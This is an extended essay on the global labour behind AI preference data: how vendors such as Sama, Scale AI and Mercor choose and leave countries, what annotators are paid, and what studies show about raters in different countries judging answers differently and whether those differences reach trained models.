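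The separation is therefore much stricter for workers than for their judgments. An annotator in Datong can't join Prolific, Toloka or Mercor, but a company in California can download a Chinese model that the annotator helped train and build a product on it. The company can also retrain the model on comparisons from its own raters. Retraining may easily change the model's tone, but it gives the company no record of whose preferences shaped the model before.

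## How do vendors choose countries, and why do they leave?

Vendors' business decisions often explain gaps in the supply of annotators that sanctions don't. Vendors recruit where enough people can do the work at a price clients will pay, and they may leave when the work, the price or the risk changes. They rarely explain these decisions in public, so most of the evidence is the record of where they have recruited and what workers and executives have told journalists and researchers.

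### What makes a country attractive

Low wages are the best-documented reason vendors choose a country. Scale AI launched Remotasks in 2017 and first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), an investigation by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández, describes both countries as natural choices because of their low wages, excellent English and history of outsourcing. Appen's chief technology officer told the magazine that the company adjusts its pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lives, so the same task costs less in a poorer country.

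*Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data work in Europe, Africa and Latin America, found that low cost did not always make Venezuelans attractive to clients. Language may be one reason. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who works for Appen, relied on Google Translate to follow some English instructions and to appeal against a suspension. Translated instructions may be enough for outlining cars in a photograph, but they would be little help in choosing between two English replies that differ mainly in tone. Vendors of English preference data therefore have fewer countries to choose from than vendors of labelled images. Demand for other languages can lead vendors to recruit in new places. Outlier, for example, has advertised for experts in Malay.

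Workers also need schooling, a computer and a reliable internet connection, which rules out many of the poorest places. Florian Schmidt, a professor who studies the labelling industry, told MIT Technology Review that the work becomes established where there is "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure".

It is harder to show that vendors look for weak labour law. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, lists weak regulation and high youth unemployment among the conditions that favour outsourcing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* reports that Jessica Pidoux, who mapped data labour in Africa, has said subcontractors can profit from hiring where governments enforce workers' rights less strictly. Both are outsiders' interpretations, and weak enforcement and low wages usually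 occur together, so a vendor's arrival in Nairobi could be due to either. Governments may also want the jobs. Arends reports that Kenyan officials celebrated a $10 million pledge, tied to 2,000 jobs, from the Philippine outsourcing company ADEC Innovations.

Time zones seem to matter less, because workers adapt to them. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that some Venezuelans started work very early to match the business hours of clients in the United States and Europe. The Sama employee who spoke to Arends worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Nairobi, which is noon to 8 p.m. in California in April.

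Clients' wish for secrecy affects how vendors organise the work. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that workers must often sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. A client with confidential material might prefer that people work in a supervised office rather than in thousands of homes, which would favour countries that already have outsourcing firms. But there is little direct evidence of this.

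Sometimes the client needs people from a certain place, even if workers are cheaper elsewhere. Dias found one project that paid people in six countries to photograph their identity documents, and another that paid Egyptians $50 to make videos resembling security camera footage.

### Sama's contracts with OpenAI

Sama's work for OpenAI is the best-documented case of a vendor that employed its annotators directly. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four employees. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people in Kenya did the work, with one team for each subject.

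OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects toxic text, not to compare chatbot answers. The case is therefore much better evidence of why an AI lab's work goes to Kenya than of whether ChatGPT learned Kenyan preferences.

The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Perrigo found that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that, or 11 to 16 per cent. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said that its workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax and that the rate also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. Even $3.74 is less than a third of the rate. Employees reported a target of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the target was 70.

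The client was supposed to decide unclear cases. One employee could not tell whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence and asked OpenAI's researchers how to label it, but the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

The arrangement ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama said it cancelled all its OpenAI work after receiving additional instructions that referred to illegal categories of image. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect such material. Managers told employees instead that Sama was reacting to a TIME investigation of its work for Facebook. TIME published that investigation on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations fit the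 dates and may be partly true.

Some workers were unhappy to lose the contract, despite the trauma they described. Most moved to other projects that didn't pay the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all language work and content moderation and focus on images and video. After March of that year, laboratories could no longer buy judgments about text from Sama's Nairobi staff, even though Kenya was as open to outsourcing as before.

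Meta remained a client for other labelling until April 2026, when it ended a major contract. Sama then announced more than 1,000 redundancies, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Workers told Arends that Meta ended the contract because a Swedish newspaper had reported on intimate footage captured by Meta's smart glasses. One said that Meta emptied the task queues on the night the story appeared and that a search for the newspaper's sources followed. Neither company answered Arends's questions, so the reason is unconfirmed. But if clients do withdraw after bad publicity, annotators have a strong incentive not to speak to reporters, and the public will know less about who does this work.

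### Venezuela's economic collapse

Workers in Venezuela signed up in large numbers before some vendors had thought of recruiting there. Around 2017, German carmakers began to spend billions on self-driving cars, which learn from video that people have labelled frame by frame. Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time, and many well-educated people with internet access suddenly needed an income in dollars. Schmidt called the timing "a freak coincidence".

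Schmidt noticed Venezuela in web traffic to labelling sites. The sociologist Julián Posada, then a doctoral student, heard him present the figures at a conference and decided to study the country. Posada recounts this in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. By mid-2018, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with the platforms Hive Micro and Spare5, where they made up 75 per cent of the workforce.

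Scale AI followed its competitors in 2019, recruiting through referral codes and social media. It gained more workers when Uber bought the company behind Spare5 and restricted access to the platform. In early 2020, Scale AI invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, a programme with training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. The pandemic then kept people at home, and membership grew quickly.

Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, follows one family who took up data work during the pandemic. Rogelio had taught computer science and María was an administrative technician. Their 13-year-old son started first, labelling roads and cars on an old laptop of the kind the government had given to schoolchildren, and earned 18 cents. Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day. Their best day was in December 2020, when the whole family earned $20. By the following summer, their weekly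 earnings on Hive had fallen below $5, the minimum they could withdraw.

Remotasks Plus followed a similar course. Within months, Scale AI stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April, telling workers it had been an experiment. Many said they never received their last payment, although Scale AI said its records showed no outstanding payments. A Scale AI executive later put average earnings in Venezuela at just over 90 cents an hour. Hernández, who is based there, signed up to check what workers said about the platform and made 11 cents in two hours, including time on a tutorial.

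Scale AI lost workers in Venezuela because pay fell, much as it would have by leaving the country. Meanwhile, the company expanded in Asia, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa, and Venezuela's share of logins to Remotasks fell.

Economic need may also affect the judgments themselves. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. They analysed 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight people who ordered data. They found that the instructions imposed the client's way of classifying things, and that workers who depended on the income had little choice but to obey. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* found that platform work was the main source of income for three-quarters of its Venezuelan respondents, which suggests how strong that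 dependence could be.

Most of the documented Venezuelan work involved images and short classification tasks, so these findings don't show how Venezuelans would compare two chatbot answers. But in that work too, a rater who needs the income could choose the answer that a reviewer is likely to approve rather than risk suspension. Ratings from workers recruited during a country's crisis could then reflect little of what they actually think.

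### Remotasks leaves Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

The crowdwork platform Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, soon after the country's president, William Ruto, had promoted it. In February, Ruto told a summit in Dubai about Brian Kipchumba, a young Remotasks user he had met at a technical college in January, according to the Kenyan news site Pulse.

Remotasks told workers in Kenya by email, "We are discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024," according to Wanga's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (2024). They were removed from their current projects and told they would be paid for completed work, but the email gave no reason for the closure. TechMoran's *Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless* (2024) quotes a version that took effect "immediately". People who tried to log in found an error page saying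 they had been blocked, and one wrote on X that the closure had left $45 stuck in an account.

Some Kenyan workers had already lost access to their earnings. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, collected testimony from former colleagues for the Data Workers' Inquiry. In December 2023, the wallet company Airtm emailed workers that it was investigating money earned through Remotasks, and they found that they couldn't withdraw it. Airtm later froze accounts, claiming that workers had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One worker Okinyi interviewed could no longer pay rent and moved in with a friend.

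Remotasks also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan that month. Gold, summarising a Rest of World investigation in Computerworld, reports that the platform blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland.

Scale AI has given more than one explanation for the closures. It told Rest of World that they were for "enhanced security protocols" and that an administrative error had caused the poor communication with workers. In 2025 it acknowledged to the news agency AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed accounts because workers broke its internal rules (Rojas, 2025, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*). It also insisted that it had paid for all completed tasks, which the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi disputes.

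These statements are hard to reconcile with the email, which told people that operations were ending in their location and accused nobody of wrongdoing. Scale AI may have found so much fraud in the three countries that it dropped them entirely. Airtm's investigation and the trade in verified accounts fit that explanation, but it remains conjecture because Scale AI has published no figures on fraud by country. If the explanation is right, honest workers lost their income because of where they lived.

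Other theories have less evidence. Citizen Digital's *X users trying to find a scapegoat for Remotasks closing* describes Kenyans looking for someone to blame in the absence of an official explanation. Some had already worried that Ruto's publicity would bring scrutiny and taxes, but that wouldn't explain the closures in Nigeria or Pakistan. Scale AI may have needed fewer general labellers as clients asked for more specialised work, but that doesn't explain why it chose those three countries. High wages are an unlikely reason, because all three are cheap places to hire.

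Scale AI excluded Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan from its platform within a month. The three countries have about 550 million inhabitants, according to United Nations estimates, which is roughly four times the population under American embargoes. The unofficial Outlier list from April 2025 omits the same countries, so the exclusion may have extended to Scale AI's expert platform and lasted at least a year. Other vendors still accepted some workers from these countries, so the effect on any one model depends on how much of its data came through Scale AI.

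### Clients with many suppliers

Clients that can easily switch vendors often influence a vendor's decision to enter or leave a country. Silva's March 2026 report for SOMO found almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon alone used 18 of the 30 or more intermediaries that SOMO linked to five large technology companies. Vendors have far fewer customers to choose from. Dias highlights SOMO's finding that a single technology company can account for 48 per cent of a vendor's profits.

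Clients have several contracts at once, so they can compare prices and move work between suppliers. SOMO's researchers argue that clients influence working conditions by cutting costs and setting tight deadlines, even though the vendor is formally responsible for the workers. Clients can also end contracts abruptly. Silva told Arends that technology companies could use the same power to secure good conditions. Amazon responded that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers, and Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025.

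American workers face similar pressures. According to Dias, Google ended its contract with Appen after American workers demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour, although the demand may not have been the reason. In September 2025, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a vendor that helped train Google's Gemini models. Rojas reports that several of them had complained about pay differences and called for better conditions.

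The large companies also share vendors. SOMO identified about 30 in total, but Amazon's 18 and the 15 each that SOMO linked to Google and Microsoft add up to 48. When a shared vendor leaves a country, several laboratories may lose its raters there at once. A laboratory can also leave a vendor when the vendor's ownership changes. Google reportedly cut ties with Scale AI over concerns about its neutrality after Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025. That change could also have altered which countries Google's data came from.

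### The move to experts

As models improved, laboratories began to need people who could find mistakes in a proof or a legal argument, which created business for companies that recruit professionals, such as Mercor. Surge AI, which supplies Anthropic, became one of the largest vendors, and Handshake, a careers network that began in American universities, started recruiting its members to train models in 2025. The newsletter *Deep Dive*, from AI for Social Impact, reports that Mercor had reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by April 2026 and paid more than 30,000 contractors over $2 million a day. That averages about $67 per contractor per day, so many probably work only a few hours.

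These workers are not all prosperous specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who take on extra work, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Posada told Hendrix that the insecure terms of gig work are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in 2025, at least 30 times what Venezuelans had averaged on Remotasks. That gap combines differences in country, skill, task and year. The table lists the reported rates.

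| Work | Country | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos of identity documents | United States | $25 per project | Dias |
| The same project | Brazil | $9 per project | Dias |
| The same project | India, Mexico, Philippines | $7 per project | Dias |
| Labelling toxic text, 2021–22 | Kenya | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Perrigo |
| Remotasks, 2022 | Venezuela | About $0.90 an hour | MIT Technology Review |
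| Various data work, 2025 | United States | $15 an hour (median) | TechEquity and AWU-CWA |
| Expert work on Outlier, 2025 | Not specified | $30 to $50 an hour | Rojas |

The identity document project is the only example here that isolates the effect of country, because everyone did the same task. Americans received about 3.6 times as much as Indians, Mexicans and Filipinos. Within the United States, the lowest pay in Outlier's expert range was twice the median pay for data work in the union survey. Location and expertise both make a large difference, but neither alone explains the 30-fold gap. The identity document project involved collecting data, though, and pay for comparing answers could vary more or less between countries.

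Minimum pay rates could reduce the savings from hiring in poorer countries. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. Rojas doesn't specify whether this applies worldwide. If it does, a vendor would save much less by hiring in Nairobi instead of Ohio, and might prefer workers who are easier to verify and pay. The minimum could then leave fewer people in poorer countries with work, though those who kept it would be far better paid.

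### Is the work moving to richer countries?

Rojas reports that most labellers still live in low-wage countries but that the industry is expanding into the United States and Europe. Expert recruitment probably contributes to this. A laboratory that wants American tax lawyers will find most of them in America, and a network built around American universities mainly reaches people who studied there. Pidoux and her co-authors, however, describe content moderation and data annotation shifting to poorer countries, particularly in Africa.

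Both accounts can be true because they concern different work. Outsourcing firms in Nairobi do a great deal of moderation and image labelling, while Mercor sells the judgment of professionals, so one kind of work can grow without the other shrinking.

The answer also depends on what one counts. Suppose Kenyans rate answers for 1,000 hours a week at $2 an hour. A laboratory then adds 1,000 hours from American lawyers at $50. No Kenyan has lost any work, but Kenya's share of the hours has fallen from 100 per cent to 50. Its share of the spending has fallen much further:

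1,000 × $2 = $2,000 for Kenya

1,000 × $50 = $50,000 for the United States

$2,000 / $52,000 ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent

Vendors' revenue therefore greatly exaggerates how far the judgments themselves have moved. The expert vendors don't publish the number of comparisons from each country.

Whether hiring experts changes where raters come from also depends on whom the experts replace. Anthropic already drew most of its raters from the United States in 2022, so replacing them with American specialists would change the raters' professions and incomes more than their country. OpenAI's InstructGPT team included many Filipinos and Bangladeshis, so replacing a team like that with American graduates would be a larger geographic shift. Expert work can also go to poorer countries. Mercor accepts residents of Nigeria, and a chemist in Lagos may be as well qualified to check a reaction as one in Boston.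 Expert hiring has probably raised richer countries' share of spending on annotation, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it has raised their share of preference judgments.

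## Do raters in different countries judge answers differently?

People in different countries judge some kinds of text differently, most clearly when they decide whether it is offensive. But individuals within a country differ much more than countries do. On everyday requests for advice or ideas, the values people prefer in an answer seem to vary little between countries. So if a vendor replaces raters in Manila with raters in Ohio, the effect on the judgments depends heavily on what the raters are judging.

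### Offensive language

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest differences between countries. The researchers asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale, from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. Each person rated 40 texts, including five harmless ones used as attention checks. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) evidently describes the same data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Participants came from an online survey pool and had to report being highly proficient in English.

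The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and a group of East Asian countries that includes China (both 0.80). Ratings differed by more than chance would explain in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Still, the largest gap, 0.39 points, is less than a third of the typical spread of ratings within a region.

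Some countries' average ratings were more extreme than their regions'. Participants in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina gave average ratings above 1.2, while those in China averaged less than 0.6. The Chinese sample was unusual, with more than two-thirds of its members aged between 30 and 50, but the regional differences remained when the researchers left it out.

Davani and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent, about 11 times as much as country (2.9 per cent) and region (0.7 per cent) combined. The rest presumably came from the comments and chance. Some of the individual differences may reflect how people use a scale, since one person's "very offensive" can be another's "somewhat offensive".

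A small share can still matter, because individual differences shrink when a developer averages over many raters from one country, while the effect of the country stays the same. Averaging over a group divides the individual variation by the number of people in it:

39.5 / 11 ≈ 3.6, the same as country and region combined

39.5 / 100 ≈ 0.4

With 11 raters from one country, the average rating depends about as much on which people happen to be recruited as on the country itself. With 100 raters, the country matters far more than who happens to be recruited. Hiring more people in the same country therefore reduces random variation in the average but doesn't reduce the country's effect on it.

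These percentages apply to comments that were much more contentious than most chatbot answers. The researchers drew half of the comments from a pool that earlier raters were likely to have disagreed about, and another 40 per cent mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion.

### Everyday questions

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for productivity hacks. The pollster YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one of four answers to each. Participants read the prompts and answers in their country's main language,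 except in India, where half used Hindi and half English.

Three of the four answers expressed different values. Most sets of answers used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. If a user is struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might draw on the user's faith and another might say that healing takes time. The other scale runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

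These scales explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as abortion and the importance of God, but they did not in Meta's survey. In all five countries, the average choice was close to the balanced answer, though many individuals were well to either side of it. Zhang and colleagues suspect the everyday prompts are the reason, since a request for a headline about a holiday in Miami is unlikely to bring out religious differences between Italians and Indians.

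The countries differed in how often people chose the fourth answer, which Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote without any instruction about values. Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53 per cent, the French 51 per cent, Brazilians 45 per cent and Indians 35 per cent. The main analysis excluded these choices because the default answer usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values and would have skewed the results. The finding that values were similar across countries is therefore based on 39 per cent of the American choices and 65 per cent of the Indian ones.

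It's unclear why Indians chose the default answer so much less often. They may have disliked its style, or it may have read awkwardly in Hindi. Some may have clicked at random, which would select each answer 25 per cent of the time, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If attentive Indians had exactly the same taste as Americans, 72 per cent of Indian choices would have to be random to produce the result:

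0.28 × 61 + 0.72 × 25 ≈ 35 per cent

Whatever the reason, American raters would have endorsed the model's usual answer much more often than Indian raters.

Raters can also express preferences only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models each write four answers to the same prompt, without asking for variety. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. A rater who would like an answer that mentions faith can't choose one if the model never writes it, and may choose the same answer as a secular neighbour. Ordinary preference datasets could therefore understate how much people disagree within and between countries.

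### Religion, politics and facts

PRISM, a dataset from 2023, was designed to include more divisive subjects. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They asked participants to discuss their own values with language models in two conversations, something controversial in their community in two more, and anything they liked in another two. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

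The ranking of the 21 models varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. But these shifts may be partly due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the results barely separated the top ten models. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, leaving at most 900 from everywhere else.

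People in different places also asked about different things. Americans brought up abortion more often than participants from any other region, so a model might rank lower in the United States because it handles that subject badly. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing people who had asked almost the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. Even on such shared questions, people preferred different answers.

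*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studied moral judgments and hate speech with 1,096 unpaid volunteers from 87 countries, recruited through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves. They rated 300 descriptions of behaviour from a dataset originally annotated mostly by white Americans, and 300 possible examples of hate speech from one originally annotated mostly by white Britons. Christians on average judged going to church to be good, while Buddhists and people with no religion judged it merely okay. Women thought it was bad to tell a woman what to do, but men tended to find it acceptable. Each description received about 38 ratings across all groups, so some of these group averages must rest on very few people.

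None of these projects was designed to compare how raters in different countries judge arithmetic or code. There is little reason to expect much disagreement when one answer is demonstrably right, although raters might still differ about how long an explanation should be. PRISM offers some indirect support for this expectation. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in a model, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, and its ratings varied far more.

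The evidence that raters in different countries judge answers differently is strongest for offence, suggestive for religion, politics and family life, and weakest for tone. The studies didn't test whether people in some countries would prefer the blunt reply for the nervous presenter, but style may partly explain why Indians and Americans differed over Llama's default answer.

| Study | People and countries | Recruitment | What people judged | Main limit |
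|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | 4,309 in 21 countries | Online survey pool, fluent English required | Offensiveness of comments | Contentious comments, all in English |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 in 5 countries | YouGov, nationally representative | Answers to everyday prompts | Only 60 prompts, none written by participants |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Prolific, English speakers | Answers in their own conversations | Small samples outside Britain and the US |
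| Santy and colleagues | 1,096 from 87 countries | Unpaid volunteers online | Acceptable behaviour and hate speech | Very unequal group sizes |

### Country, language and values

Differences in how two countries' raters judge answers may have little to do with nationality. Egyptian and Australian participants, for example, may also differ in age, religion, schooling and command of English.

Davani and colleagues adjusted their results for age, gender and socio-economic status, one at a time, and the regional differences remained. They also gave half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language, and regional differences were somewhat smaller in that half. So detailed instructions like those OpenAI gave its raters can probably reduce national differences but not remove them.

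Participants completed a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly explained the differences between regions. People whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive.

A country's average care score had a larger estimated effect, 0.27 points, but it was not statistically significant. With only 21 countries to compare, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence that values explain differences between people in the same country is therefore stronger than the evidence that they explain differences between countries. The within-country evidence also suggests that a laboratory could find a wide range of moral views in a single country.

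The effects of language and country are hard to separate. Santy and colleagues measured how closely each group's average ratings followed the original dataset labels, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For acceptable behaviour, the correlation was 0.76 for native English speakers and 0.62 for everyone else. For hate speech, it was 0.70 and 0.46. When raters were grouped by where they had lived longest, the correlation for acceptable behaviour was 0.76 for people from English-speaking countries and 0.45 for Latin Americans. Some of that gap could be due to language, since the material was in English.

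Sample size probably widened the gap too. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings of acceptable behaviour, or about 28 per description, while Latin Americans supplied only 281, fewer than one per description. An average of 28 opinions varies much less by chance than a single opinion, so the Latin American ratings would follow the labels less closely even if both groups had the same views. But sample size can't explain everything, because volunteers from a "Confucian" group of countries supplied just 528 ratings and scored 0.75, almost the same as the English-speaking group.

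In the D3CODE data, participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and the East Asian group. If these reports simply reflected command of English, one would expect the opposite. People rating in a second language may be less willing to admit confusion, and if they guess instead, their guesses could be mistaken for a national difference in taste.

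People within the same country or group still disagree a lot. On a scale where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means agreement is no better than chance, Santy and colleagues found that people from English-speaking countries scored 0.51 on acceptable behaviour and 0.40 on hate speech. In PRISM's American sample, Kirk and colleagues found that even the model most likely to win when a participant saw it alongside three others won only 45 per cent of the time, so many Americans don't share the average "American preference" in a dataset.

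### Do ratings record preferences at all?

Some disagreement may not reflect preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often give a rating without having a view, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave quite different answers.

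Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether individual raters in PRISM were consistent, and found 683 cases in which one person had rated two almost identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or one in five, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

PluriHarms is a 2026 dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are. One person gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request worded differently. Most ratings were more consistent. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71 per cent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart.

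Ghafouri and colleagues examined only 44 cases of inconsistent PRISM ratings and classified 57 per cent of them as showing no real preference. They had selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentage doesn't apply to PRISM ratings as a whole. PRISM's method may have added to the inconsistency. The slider showed no numbers, and participants saw several answers together, so someone might have marked a greeting down because a better one appeared beside it.

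Random inconsistency is more likely to hide differences between countries than to create them. If people are as likely to rate too high as too low, their errors mostly cancel out in a large group, and Davani and colleagues had more than 500 people in every region. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

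But inconsistent raters can also differ systematically in how they judge harm. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores may be automatic, because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent. Even so, a vendor that applied stricter consistency checks in one country than in another could create an apparent national difference.

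One reply to the objection is that inconsistent choices still contain information. A person who picks answer A three times out of four weakly prefers it, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses such probabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply when raters are weighing real considerations, but not when they have no view or are reacting to irrelevant wording. They reject the suggestion that careless raters cause most of the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

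Their argument is stronger for comparisons between countries when groups understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently for years, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem. If these interpretations vary by country, a reward model would treat different readings of the instructions as different preferences. The risk is greatest with loose instructions like those Anthropic gave its raters in 2022.

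### Platform workers and their compatriots

Platform workers can differ from other people in their country, even when a laboratory tries to recruit a typical group. Besides running the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling platform to build a preference dataset called Community Alignment. They tried to match the annotators in each country to its generative AI users by age, gender, ethnicity and education, but didn't fully succeed.

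The difficulty is clearest in India, where 69 per cent of the 1,192 annotators were men, 74 per cent were aged 18 to 34 and only 4 per cent were 55 or older. About 82 per cent had completed post-secondary education, a far higher share than among all Indian adults. The figure for American annotators was 77 per cent, so the Indian annotators were closer in education to them than to most Indians.

The way the work was set up caused some of this imbalance. People over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and often needed help by video call. Everyone needed basic English, even to judge answers in Hindi, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff had to check annotators' written explanations. Low wages don't explain the imbalance, since the pay of $28 to $90 an hour was high for this kind of work.

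Zhang and colleagues then selected 2,215 of the annotators to form groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance education as well, and warn against treating the result as fully representative. Kirk and colleagues' British and American samples from Prolific were meant to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity but deviated from it somewhat. Matching also can't correct for whatever leads people to join a platform, such as being comfortable with technology or needing extra income.

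It's less clear how much this changes the judgments. Among Santy and colleagues' volunteers, college-educated people's ratings of acceptable behaviour correlated at 0.74 with the original labels, compared with 0.67 for people with a high school education. The difference is modest, and age or nationality could account for some of it.

If educated English speakers around the world tend to think alike, platform samples will make countries look more similar than they are. The existing studies can't show whether this happens. In a study of offensive comments, Davani and colleagues found regional differences even among people who were all fluent in English. Zhang and colleagues found similar values in samples that represented whole populations, but their study was about everyday advice, so the contrast could easily come from the task.

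A direct test would give the same prompts to platform workers and to a representative sample in each country. Meta has recruited both groups in the same five countries, so its 60 survey prompts would be a good starting point. If hired annotators in India chose Llama's default answer much more often than the 35 per cent in YouGov's sample, that would suggest recruiting through a platform makes Indian preferences look more American than they are.

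## Do those differences reach the trained model?

One experiment has shown that differences between groups of raters, such as men and women, can reach the trained model. The evidence that differences between countries do so is much weaker. Researchers have found that trained models answer survey questions more like Americans than like Nigerians or Jordanians, but they compared finished models, which differed in much more than where the raters lived. The text a model first learned from, the raters' instructions and the rules for discarding ratings could all produce the same pattern.

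### Pooling two groups

Suppose two groups of raters compare answers A and B. In group 1, 70 per cent prefer A, but in group 2 only 20 per cent do. A developer who pools their judgments sees only the overall share for A. If group 2 supplies a share s of the judgments, the overall share is:

0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.7 − 0.5s

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits these choices is ln(share preferring A / share preferring B). Without group 2, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

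| Share of judgments from group 2 | Overall share preferring A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

The ranking reverses once group 2 supplies more than 40 per cent of the judgments. Below that point, group 2 only narrows A's lead. If a developer recruits a few raters from a missing country, the same answers may therefore still win, although training will push the model towards them less strongly.

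The example assumes that every judgment counts equally, that there is enough data for the reward model to match the overall shares, and that the rater's group can't be inferred from the prompt. The last assumption often fails. If the users who ask about fasting during Ramadan are mostly Muslim, the reward model can learn which answers they prefer without any data on who the raters are.

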